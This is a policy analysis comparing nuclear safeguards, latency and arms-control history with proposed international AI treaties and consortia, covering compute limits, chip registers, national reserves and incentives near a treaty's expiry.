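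### What nuclear safeguards measure

The IAEA explains that the "exclusive purpose" of safeguards under the NPT is to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to explosives. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes their technical objective, the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material".

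A significant quantity is roughly one bomb's worth of material. Detection is timely if inspectors notice a loss about as fast as a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The traditional detection goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. *Diversion and non compliance* (2022), from the Vienna research center VCDNP, says that "diversion" is not a technical term, although the meaning of non-compliance depends on it.

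Most safeguards work is accounting. A state declares what nuclear material it holds at each site, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check the declaration. Between visits they rely on equipment. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

Even careful accounting leaves gaps. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 25 bombs' worth, at its pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai. It later cut the figure to 59 kilograms after revising its estimates of how much had decayed or gone into waste. Nobody found evidence of diversion. If the Rokkasho plant separates 3.2 tons a year, as its operator plans, a 1 percent measurement error would be 32 kilograms a year, or four bombs' worth.

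Accounting also cannot find a plant that a state has not declared, as Iraq's program before 1991 showed. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for undeclared material. NTI's *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (2020) still lists the detection of undeclared activities among the system's open problems. To decide where to look, the IAEA (2014) uses acquisition path analysis, which identifies the technically possible ways for a state to obtain material for a bomb. The analysis does not consider what the government wants.

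Safeguards therefore do not measure intentions. Inspectors can report that all of Japan's declared plutonium is accounted for, but they cannot say what a future cabinet will do with it. They can warn of a diversion, but the warning helps only if it comes early enough. Turning enriched uranium gas into bomb parts takes only one to three weeks, so inspectors could meet their goal of detecting a diversion within one month and still be too late.

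### How Article IV keeps latency lawful

Article IV of the NPT affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not name specific technologies. Iran reads it as covering enrichment, while American governments have argued that it gives no specific right to enrich. Either way, the treaty does not limit the number of centrifuges, the size of a stockpile or the level of enrichment. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent alarmed its enemies, but the NPT itself does not forbid it.

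Limits on latency come from separate bargains. The 2015 Iran deal capped centrifuges and uranium for a fixed period. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. South Korea accepted similar restraints because it needed American consent.

An AI treaty with a training threshold would work like the NPT, since everything below the threshold would be lawful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a stricter bargain, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Access to the chips would then be a reward for compliance instead of a right. Belfield expects this to be practical because the chip industry is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers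 worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. The condition would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips, or on chips that a state bought before the treaty.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and neither had joined the NPT. Both worked on uranium enrichment in secret. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987. Each government told the other before it told the public.

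By 1987 Argentina and Brazil had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, who began inviting each other to plants that no international inspector had seen. In 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to verify compliance. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA joined the arrangement through a four-party agreement later that year. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

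Neither country gave up enrichment, so mutual inspection did little to lengthen the time either would need to build a bomb. It mainly helped each country learn about the other's program. An Argentine engineer who had worked on enrichment could judge a Brazilian plant better than most outsiders, and would report to the government with the most to fear from that plant.

The arrangement has limits. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels during IAEA visits, saying it wanted to protect their design, and Brazil and the agency agreed that inspectors would check the uranium going in and out. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has adopted the Additional Protocol. The case is weak evidence that inspections create trust, because relations had improved and the generals had left office before the inspections began. But it does show that two capable states can keep their latency and still reassure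 each other.

The bargain was easier because each side inspected about as much as it opened to the other. Members of a consortium would be less equal. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could pass most decisions alone, and a smaller member might see little point in opening its data centers to a partner it could not inspect in return.

### Urenco keeps the technology closed

Urenco enriches uranium for power companies. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom founded it in 1971 to combine their work on centrifuges. The three governments supervise the company through a committee that decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new plant abroad (Hibbs and Rengifo, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, 2013).

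The founders learned early that designs can be stolen from a shared plant. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs that were later used in secret programs in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. The governments tightened their controls, and today a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), holds the designs and makes the machines. Urenco and a French company own ETC jointly. Hibbs and Rengifo call the enrichment plants "black boxes" because the companies that run them do not have access to the technology inside. A few people outside ETC, such as safety regulators and workers who assemble the centrifuges, see limited parts of it.

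The *Cardiff Agreement* (2005), which brought France into the arrangement, has rules that an AI consortium could copy. A committee of the four governments must agree unanimously before any centrifuge technology leaves their territories. Owning shares in ETC, the joint company, gives nobody access to classified information, and national agencies must report any loss of it to one another. The governments also promise not to support commercial centrifuge research outside ETC unless ETC has declined the project.

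Urenco restricts access to know-how much more than it restricts capacity. By the end of 2012 its plants could perform 16.9 million SWU a year. A bomb made from natural uranium takes 4,730 SWU, so the plants could do enough work for about ten bombs a day if someone rearranged them to make weapon-grade material. A host government could seize a plant, but it would struggle to repair or copy the centrifuges without ETC's help.

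Nobody has tested the black box against a host that wanted a bomb. France and the United States, the two countries that later agreed to host plants with ETC's technology, already had nuclear weapons. Germany and the Netherlands also host plants, but they are founders whose engineers helped develop the centrifuge, and their latency comes partly from the shared project.

A consortium could similarly let members use its models without seeing the weights or the training methods. The models would be harder to protect than centrifuges, because a member state could collect their answers and train another model on them. A customer learns nothing about centrifuges from a shipment of enriched uranium. The consortium's staff would still learn the training methods, as Khan learned centrifuge technology.

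### The 1946 plan to spread plants among countries

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, and its consultants under David Lilienthal, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control. Their plan, published as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) and usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, is the closest historical parallel to an exclusive AGI consortium.

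A new Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that made fissionable material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run small research reactors and some power reactors under license. The committee thought inspection alone would fail if nations kept the dangerous plants, because the nations would still be rivals and inspectors with no other work would not keep their skills up to date. The Authority's scientists would also act as inspectors when they visited national laboratories.

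The plan also removed the need to judge a country's intentions. A country that mined uranium or built a separation plant would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose, so "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Under the NPT, by contrast, a declared enrichment plant is lawful.

The committee thought the Authority might collapse or a country might seize the plants on its soil. United Nations guards could provide little more than token protection, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs. The committee estimated that the aggressor would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and that everyone would recognize the seizure as a danger signal.

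To keep that year, the Authority would hold small stockpiles and "denature" them by mixing in other isotopes to make the material unsuitable for bombs. The committee overestimated how well this would work, since lower-grade plutonium can still explode.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that removed the great powers' veto over punishments. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. The original plan also had a weakness. The committee noted that the existing plants would stay in the United States during the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country in a favorable position, which was unlikely to reassure the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these negotiations for lessons about governing AI.

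No government has implemented the plan, so the year of warning it is meant to provide is only an estimate. But unlike the NPT, it would give every host country a fallback without a separate national program.

### The MIRI draft's limits on training and chips

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty is the one Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would bar everyone, including any consortium, from moving toward superintelligence, although Scher and colleagues mention a closely monitored global project as one condition for lifting the ban later. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections.

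The draft limits new models to 10^24 FLOP and further training of old ones to 10^23. Even below those limits, a developer planning a new run above 10^22 would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These rules would remove most of the practice that keeps a national team skilled, but leave in place the team, the chips and the models trained before the treaty.

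To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. They would update the register every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

A state could still hide a larger cluster. The table combines the draft's assumed training speed for an H100 with its judgments about how easily others could find such a cluster.

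| Hidden chips (H100s) | How easily others could find them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A higher compute limit is easier to verify, but it leaves members with more latency. A state could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP with a cluster that inspectors might never find. To break MacAskill's limit of 10^27 within a year, it would have to hide more than 30,000 chips, which are much easier to find.

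Under the draft, monitors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and the Executive Council could cap annual production so that members replace old chips without building up a stock. Of the AI rules considered here, this cap most directly addresses the growth in chips that shortens the response window in Gan's model. It would also need a rule on when old chips must be retired. If a state with 100,000 chips buys 25,000 a year to replace those that are four years old, but keeps the old ones running until they are ten, it will eventually have 250,000. The draft partly deals with this by counting a discarded chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

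The treaty would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Chips lose their value within a few years, but a state that joined the treaty, built factories and then left could keep making chips for much longer.

### Checks on chip use and research

A declared data center could start a forbidden training run, so inspectors would need to do more than count chips. Under the MIRI draft, they could stay on site, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the owner described them honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training by current methods moves much more data between chips than serving customers does, so slow connections would make large training runs impractical but still let the data center serve customers. If inspectors could not tell what a data center was doing, its owner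 would have to switch the chips off.

Slow connections are a promising safeguard because the state would have to install faster equipment before breaking out, which would lengthen breakout time and be visible to inspectors. But such limits would not stop a permitted model from doing AI research, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies now use models for a growing part of their own research, so this gap in the limits is more serious than it was.

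The research bans are the most controversial part of the draft treaty. The treaty would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, better AI chips, and forms of AI that do not depend on machine learning. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would continue. Governments would track specialists' jobs and whereabouts, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

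Scher and colleagues justify the bans by pointing to the speed of progress. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half to keep preventing the same training. They add that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

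But a research ban is also the hardest rule to verify. A few people with ordinary computers can look for a better algorithm, and they don't need a large building that a satellite could find. People would also still know what they had discovered before the ban. And the ban would stop a consortium from sharing its methods with members, when access to those methods is part of what might persuade them to join.

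Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry before it could break out, and others would have plenty of time to intervene. They rejected this option because they thought the world would lose too much useful AI and that strong verification could make up for a shorter breakout time. Their draft would thus allow substantial latency, even though it aims to stop frontier development altogether.

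### Scientists and shared data centers

MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would limit what its scientists could take home. They would sign non-compete clauses, work in separate groups, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. MAGIC would also vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries.

These rules would not affect researchers who had never worked for MAGIC. They would also be weakest in a breakout, because the courts of the scientist's home country would usually have to enforce a non-compete clause, and that country's government might be the one hiring. A former MAGIC scientist's move to a national program would still be a useful warning. MAGIC would know whom it had employed and could ask where they were working, much as the MIRI draft would track specialists.

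The Intelsat plan, published by Forethought, comes closest to the geographic distribution proposed in 1946. It would spread data centers among the founding members, with shared kill switches and divided model weights. MacAskill presents the switches and divided weights mainly as a defense against an American takeover.

The balance would be less even than the one Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. The United States would host half of the project's computing capacity, and if the eight other founders shared the rest equally, each would host about 6 percent. After a collapse, the United States would have eight times the project computing capacity of any other founder, as well as the private data centers already on its soil. The others could match it only by acting together.

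Seizing a data center would also help a state sooner than seizing a plutonium plant would have in 1946. The committee counted on a year or more between seizure and a useful arsenal. A state could use seized chips at once, and if it lacked the project's weights, it would need only to complete a training run, which could take weeks at a large site. To give others the same warning, the switches would have to disable the chips permanently or keep them off until several governments agreed to restart them. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, and chips that stop working unless several parties renew their licenses, as extra barriers to leaving a treaty. Engineers have not yet shown that such locks would withstand a government with physical possession of the chips.

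The table compares what each rule would limit in a dormant program.

| Rule | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits (MIRI draft) | Practice on large models, further training of old ones | Chips, staff, stored weights |
| Chip register and declared sites (MIRI draft) | Hidden stocks | The size of declared stocks |
| Production cap (MIRI draft) | Growth of the reserve | Chips that states already own |
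| Checks on chip use (MIRI draft) | Forbidden runs at declared sites | Hidden sites, AI research by permitted models |
| Research bans (MIRI draft) | Better training methods | Existing knowledge, small secret teams |
| Non-compete clauses (MAGIC) | Scientists who return home | Everyone the consortium never hired |
| Spread data centers and shared switches (Intelsat plan) | The head start from a seizure or collapse | National and private data centers |

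None of these rules limits electricity supply, data center buildings or the storage of training data, so a state could prepare all three openly and lawfully. The MIRI draft would, however, require developers to show inspectors the data for medium-sized runs. Rules on chips slow a breakout most, because chips are scarce and visible. Rules about people and ideas are useful mainly because they produce witnesses.

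### Signs that separate a reserve from a breakout

In the nuclear cases, the most telling evidence was activity that a state's civilian industry did not need. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent but had no power reactor that used it. Japan has far more plutonium than it can soon use, but the material is under inspection and its history explains the surplus. Work on turning nuclear material into a weapon is more suspicious than either, because a power company never needs it.

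The same approach gives a list of signs for AI. Nobody has tested them, since no consortium exists.

| Area | Consistent with a reserve | Points to a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Purchases that match customers' demand | Undeclared clusters, transfers without notice |
| Connections between chips | Upgrades that the owner announces | Training-grade links at a site declared for serving customers |
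| Customers | Short interruptions for maintenance | Several sites clear out customers while their power use stays high |
| Staff | Specialists in ordinary jobs, available for interview | Specialists in large runs who leave together and cannot be found |
| Methods | Permitted runs that use approved techniques | New techniques, especially for training across small scattered sites |
| Inspectors | Limits on what they see, with another way to check | Refusal to open a site where other signs have appeared |

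Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so a sign's value depends on how often honest members would also show it. For example, the other members might put the chance that one member is breaking out at 5 percent, then see its engineers move to a state laboratory. If 80 percent of breakouts and 20 percent of honest reserves would produce that sign, the chance rises only to 17 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 46 percent. If they instead find a hidden cluster, which 80 percent of breakouts but only 1 percent of honest reserves would have, the chance rises from 5 to 81 percent.

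Good rules make it easier to tell hedging from cheating. Before a treaty requires owners to register their chips, many honest companies have unregistered clusters, so finding one is weak evidence of cheating. Once registration is cheap and compulsory, few honest owners will fail to register, and an unregistered cluster becomes stronger evidence. The 1946 committee wanted the same advantage when it proposed to make the operation illegal whatever the motive. A consortium could gain it without banning reserves, by requiring members to declare their teams, practice runs and activation plans. A secret team would then be strong evidence of cheating, because an honest member would probably have declared it.

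The signs also have to appear early enough for inspectors to act. Under the MIRI draft, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a question about its conduct and five days to explain. If the Executive Council then ordered a special inspection, the government would have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors might arrive about a week after the first question if the council decided quickly. That is soon enough to interrupt a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which takes at least 12 days, but a run of 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would be over in a few hours. If the threshold is low, the useful signs are those that appear before the run, such as new connections between chips.

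The council's members would have to agree unanimously to let inspectors enter. Since the United States and China would both sit on it, either could block a special inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other. Smaller members would have no such protection, and in an American-led consortium they would face a similar problem with its largest member.

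### Whether a treaty should permit national reserves

The debate over national reserves under a consortium has hardly begun, so the arguments for and against them come mostly from related questions. A total ban is unrealistic as long as companies may own chips and employ engineers, so the choice is whether a government may organize these resources into a standing reserve, with a team that practices for frontier training and a plan to requisition chips.

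Supporters of a reserve can argue that the consortium might break up, have its models stolen, or fall under the control of one member. A country that had dismantled its own capacity would then have nothing to fall back on. Ward-Jackson and McBride make this argument about Europe's dependence on foreign companies, and dependence on a single consortium would be more complete.

Japan's record gives this argument some support, since the country has hedged for half a century without building a bomb or being attacked. But the American guarantee never failed, so nobody knows whether hedging would have protected Japan if it had. Sweden let its nuclear option lapse and remained secure. A dormant AI program would also lose much of its value within a few years, so its owner would be paying for less protection each year.

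A reserve could also restrain the consortium, because the leading state has more reason to treat members fairly if they can leave and build their own models. But the evidence that nuclear latency gives states this kind of influence is modest, and a reserve would be least useful as a check when the consortium was most powerful.

Opponents can reply that every reserve shortens the warning time, as Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium did. A trained team with chips and rehearsed software would put an AI program in a similar position. This is the best-supported objection because it follows from how breakout time is calculated and does not depend on anyone's motives.

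Reserves would also make inspections more expensive. A plant such as Rokkasho needs inspectors around the clock while it runs, but a country with only a few power reactors needs far fewer visits. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would also have to check each national team's people, code and practice runs. The added expense matters if governments will pay for only a limited amount of monitoring, as in Gan's model.

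The last objection is that reserves create suspicion. The 1946 committee believed that competition between nations over uranium "might easily produce intolerable tensions". Since then, latency has contributed to attacks on Iraq and Iran, but Argentina and Brazil kept their latent capability and became less suspicious of each other, and few governments worry about the enrichment plants in Germany and the Netherlands. In the calmer cases, outsiders could inspect the civilian plants and the governments involved were on good terms. Hidden work and a history of conflict made the other cases dangerous.

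On balance, the nuclear cases support permitting capacity that has an open civilian use, but they give little support to a separate national team that prepares for breakout. The 1946 plan suggests better insurance for consortium members. If the project spread its data centers, staff and operating knowledge more evenly, each host would still have some capacity if the project failed, and the project's employees would be on site to notice if a host seized a facility. Members would still be exposed if the project were slow or incompetent, because they would all depend on the same methods. Countries outside the project would gain nothing and would have stronger reasons to keep their own reserves.

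### How large a permitted reserve could be

If a treaty permits reserves, it needs a limit that leaves time to respond. The limit follows from the training formula:

largest safe reserve (in chips) = FLOP of the dangerous run ÷ (useful speed of each chip × time needed to detect and stop it)

Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10^27 FLOP, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the other members need 60 days to notice a breakout and stop it. The largest safe reserve is then about 480,000 chips. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the limit falls to about 160,000 chips after one year and 54,000 after two.

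By Abecassis and colleagues' count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in October 2025, which would have put it over the limit from the start. China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Without buying any more chips, China would have passed the limit after about eight months and the other G7 countries after about 20 months. These counts omit many chips, so the real dates would be earlier.

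A simple cap on the number of chips would therefore fail immediately for the largest members and soon afterward for many others, unless it forced companies to scrap equipment that their customers use. Limiting how many chips a member can connect for training is more practical. A country with a million chips in clusters of 50,000, joined only by slow links, could serve its customers but would need time to assemble a large training site. Inspectors would have to check the links continuously and lower the permitted cluster size as training methods improved. Research on training across distant sites would weaken this limit, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict such research. Members could instead shorten their response time. If they could detect and stop a run in 10 days instead of 60, each could safely keep six times as many chips.

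## What latent programs do as exclusive rights near expiry

Limits on national reserves last only as long as the treaty that contains them. If a consortium's exclusive rights end on a known date, each member can plan for what follows. Early in the term, a member would have strong reasons not to prepare to train frontier models again. Its chips and skills would lose much of their value before it could use them, and if caught, it would lose its benefits for years. Near the end, the chips would still be new when the ban lifted, and a member caught preparing would lose its benefits only for the remaining months. Every member would also know that its rivals faced the same expiry date, and would have reason to expect them to prepare.

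### Two states and a known end date

A small example shows how these incentives combine. Two rival states belong to a treaty that ends on a fixed date, and each receives benefits worth 2 a year as long as it complies. A state can give up 1, once, to prepare for the treaty's end, but the other members notice after a year and stop its benefits for the rest of the term. If only one state is ready when the treaty ends, it gains 4 and its rival loses 6. If both or neither are ready, neither state gains or loses anything.

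The table gives one state's total from now until the treaty ends, including what it gains or loses on the last day.

| Years left | Both wait | It prepares, rival waits | It waits, rival prepares | Both prepare | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Wait |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Do what the rival does |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −2 | 1 | Prepare |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 1 | Prepare |

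With five years left, a state does better by waiting, whether its rival waits (10 against 5) or prepares (4 against 1). With one year left, it does better by preparing, whether its rival waits (5 against 2) or prepares (1 against −4). Both states therefore prepare and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get if both waited. With three years left, a state waits if it expects its rival to wait and prepares if it doesn't, so a false rumor that one state is preparing could start both programs.

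The best choice also depends on how long preparation takes. A state that can prepare in a year will start in the last year, when it has no benefits left to lose, but a state that needs four years never starts, because it would have to begin while it still had more to lose than to gain. A dormant program shortens preparation, so it could lead a state to cheat in the final year when it would otherwise have complied to the end.

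A chance of renewal makes waiting more attractive, because a state that prepares may lose its benefits in the next term too. Suppose the treaty might be renewed for five years, during which a state that has prepared would get nothing. If the chance of renewal is above about 31 percent, waiting is best in the last year whatever the rival does, and if it is below about 21 percent, preparing is best. But a state that has already prepared gains more if the treaty ends, so it has reason to oppose renewal. Seeing this, its rival may prepare as well because it expects the treaty to end.

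### Japan and the end of the NPT's first term

Article X of the NPT gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. A conference would then decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not simply let the treaty expire, but a fixed extension would have given members another date to reconsider it.

According to Kurosawa's *Beyond the 1995 NPT Conference* (1996), Japanese governments led by the Liberal Democratic Party had favored a "long-term" extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) over an indefinite one. The question became urgent in 1993. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the treaty, and in May it tested a missile that could reach most of Japan. It suspended its withdrawal in June.

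The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Tokyo that July. Their declaration mentioned indefinite extension only as an objective (UK Parliament, 1993). According to *Nuclear Option for Japan?*, a Los Angeles Times editorial of the time, the wording was weak because Japan had refused to commit to anything stronger.

Officials gave different reasons for the refusal. Foreign Minister Kabun Muto said Japan needed time to reach a national consensus, and Kurosawa confirms that Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa could not get consensus even within the LDP. The Christian Science Monitor's *Korea Prompts Japan to Review No-Nukes Policy* reported that some officials wanted to keep the nuclear option open in case North Korea became a nuclear threat or the United States failed to protect Japan. Others said they only wanted to press the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals.

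South Korea's ambassador asked Japan to explain its hesitation, and a senior Japanese diplomat admitted that some countries had become suspicious. At the end of July, Muto promised Southeast Asian governments that Japan would support indefinite extension, but pointed out that the treaty had a withdrawal clause. According to the Roanoke Times' *Minister Says Japan May Need Own Arsenal* (1993), he added that if the American umbrella was not enough, it was important to have the will that "we can do it".

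A new coalition government settled the matter in August, when Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa endorsed indefinite extension in his first policy speech. There was little debate inside or outside the government. Kurosawa thinks the main aim was to end the suspicion that Japan planned to build a bomb. Japan's plutonium program, North Korea's behavior and Japan's refusal in July had all fed that suspicion. The government also argued that Japan's civilian nuclear industry depended on the treaty.

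In the two-state example, a state starts to prepare near the end of a term. Japan hedged more mildly by trying to keep a future decision date, and there is no sign that it sped up any weapons work. Construction of the Rokkasho plant began in 1993 under plans from the 1980s, but a suspicious neighbor could easily have taken it for preparation.

Japan also gave up little by agreeing. It could still leave the treaty, as Muto had pointed out, and it kept its plutonium and plants. Critics in Japan, including the mayor of Hiroshima and some academics, argued that states without nuclear weapons would no longer be able to use the threat of not renewing the treaty to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

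At the conference in New York in April and May 1995, 116 states spoke in the general debate. About 80 supported extending the treaty indefinitely and about 20 opposed it. The conference adopted the extension without a vote on 11 May, along with decisions to strengthen the treaty's regular reviews and to set out principles for disarmament.

The decision removed the treaty's end date, so Japan had no final year to prepare for, but officials still considered nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later, the Japan Defense Agency's *Concerning the Problem of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) examined what nuclear option might suit Japan now that the treaty was permanent. The study advised against building nuclear weapons, but Japan's underlying hedge remained in place.

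### The expiry schedule of the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran deal is closer to an expiring consortium, because most of its limits had staggered end dates. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, and use only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its main plant at Natanz. It had previously installed about 19,000 centrifuges. In return, other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The limits took effect in January 2016.

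| Date | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The UN embargo on trade in conventional arms |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's ballistic missile program |
| January 2024 | The ban on building up a stock of partly finished advanced centrifuges |
| October 2025 | The UN resolution behind the deal, including the power to restore sanctions quickly |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz |
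| January 2031 | The limits on enrichment level and stockpile, and the ban on enrichment at the underground Fordow plant |
| 2036 | Special monitoring of centrifuge manufacture |
| 2041 | Special monitoring of uranium mining and milling |

Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date, and neither did its obligations under the NPT.

Breakout time was more than a year at first, and both sides expected it to fall well before the last limits ended. In 2016 the Associated Press obtained a confidential Iranian plan to replace the old centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 more efficient ones, starting in the eleventh year of the deal, which it calculated could cut breakout time to six months or less. President Barack Obama said in April 2015 that the more relevant fear was that in years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges might shrink breakout time almost to zero.

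The end of the stockpile and enrichment limits would have mattered even more. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said in 2014 that the country would eventually need a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year to fuel its power reactor. Enriching reactor fuel further to make one bomb takes about 1,760 SWU, which a 190,000 SWU plant could supply in a little over three days, not counting the time to rearrange the centrifuges. All of this would have been lawful until Iran diverted the material.

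The deal also let Iran do limited research on advanced centrifuges throughout the term. Iran would have had ten years to improve them before it could install them in large numbers, so it could have prepared for expiry without breaking the rules.

### What the early collapse can show

The United States left the deal in May 2018. President Trump called its expiry dates unacceptable. A government that expects a rival to be stronger when an agreement ends may therefore end it sooner, while the rival is still weak. Trump also complained that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its actions in the region, so it is impossible to say how much the dates contributed to his decision.

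Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, then began exceeding them in steps in July 2019. By February 2020 its breakout time had fallen below four months. Once Iran decided to rebuild its capacity, it needed well under a year, because the deal had left it with its engineers, its designs and thousands of stored centrifuges. A consortium that leaves its members similar assets should expect them to recover as fast when its rules lapse.

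The deal formally ended on schedule, though not in the way its drafters intended. Britain, France and Germany's power to restore UN sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They began the process on 28 August, two months after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and on 18 October Iran declared that all the limits were over.

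The clearest effect of an expiry date in Iran's case was on the states that enforced the deal. In the two-state example, a penalty weakens as the term runs out. The Europeans were going to lose their penalty altogether, so they had to use it before the expiry date or give it up. If members of an AI consortium could impose sanctions only until a certain date, they might similarly rush to impose them just before it.

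Iran's conduct is much weaker evidence of how hedgers behave near the end of a term. Its early compliance fits the prediction that waiting is best at the start, but sanctions relief would explain it equally well. Iran then responded to American sanctions by breaking the limits more than six years before the cap on centrifuges was due to end. Nobody can know whether it would otherwise have waited for January 2026, built a large lawful program afterward, or accepted a longer deal.

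### Battleships at the end of the naval treaties

In one case of naval arms control, the limits did last until they were due to expire. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size and guns of warships that the major powers had not yet built, which is why Finke compares it with a limit on AI training. The powers also agreed to pause battleship construction, and in 1930 they extended the pause to the end of 1936.

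A party could leave the treaty with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its navy had already asked its designers that autumn for a ship far above the treaty's 35,000-ton limit. Japan started building that ship, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the pause, but designed them to stay within the old limit, which it still hoped to preserve.

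The naval powers prepared on paper, so a treaty on ships could not stop the work and foreign observers could hardly see it. Members of an AI consortium could likewise spend the last years of a term planning large runs and testing methods in small ones. The naval case shows that states with engineers and shipyards can start work almost as soon as a ban ends. It does not show that the end date caused the race, since Japan had already invaded Manchuria and wanted a larger fleet.

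### Whether a restart would turn into a race

When a ban ends, several states with latent programs can restart at once. Scholars of nuclear disarmament have debated a similar moment for decades, when countries that dismantled their nuclear weapons consider rebuilding them.

Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. The threat of destruction would still deter attackers, because their victim could rearm and retaliate. As *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* recounts, Schell compared this to chess players who call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. Accidental war would be far less likely, because no weapon would be ready to launch. Michael Mazarr developed the idea in 1997 under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". He thought it had great promise but admitted it was still too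 rudimentary for a final judgment.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, replied in the same year that states would hurry to rearm in case a rival did so first and gained an advantage. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he argued that any sensible nuclear state would cheat on a ban, because warheads are small and easy to hide. He predicted "a mad scramble to rearm" if a state feared for its existence.

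The economist Thomas Schelling (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *A world without nuclear weapons?*. He defined having the bomb by how many weapons a government could produce by what date. By that definition, the nuclear powers would never stop having it, even after disarming. Each would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and targets for disabling the others' facilities. In a crisis, the first to finish a weapon could bomb its rivals' plants, or demand that they stop work and admit its inspectors. Schelling therefore expected every crisis to become a nuclear crisis.

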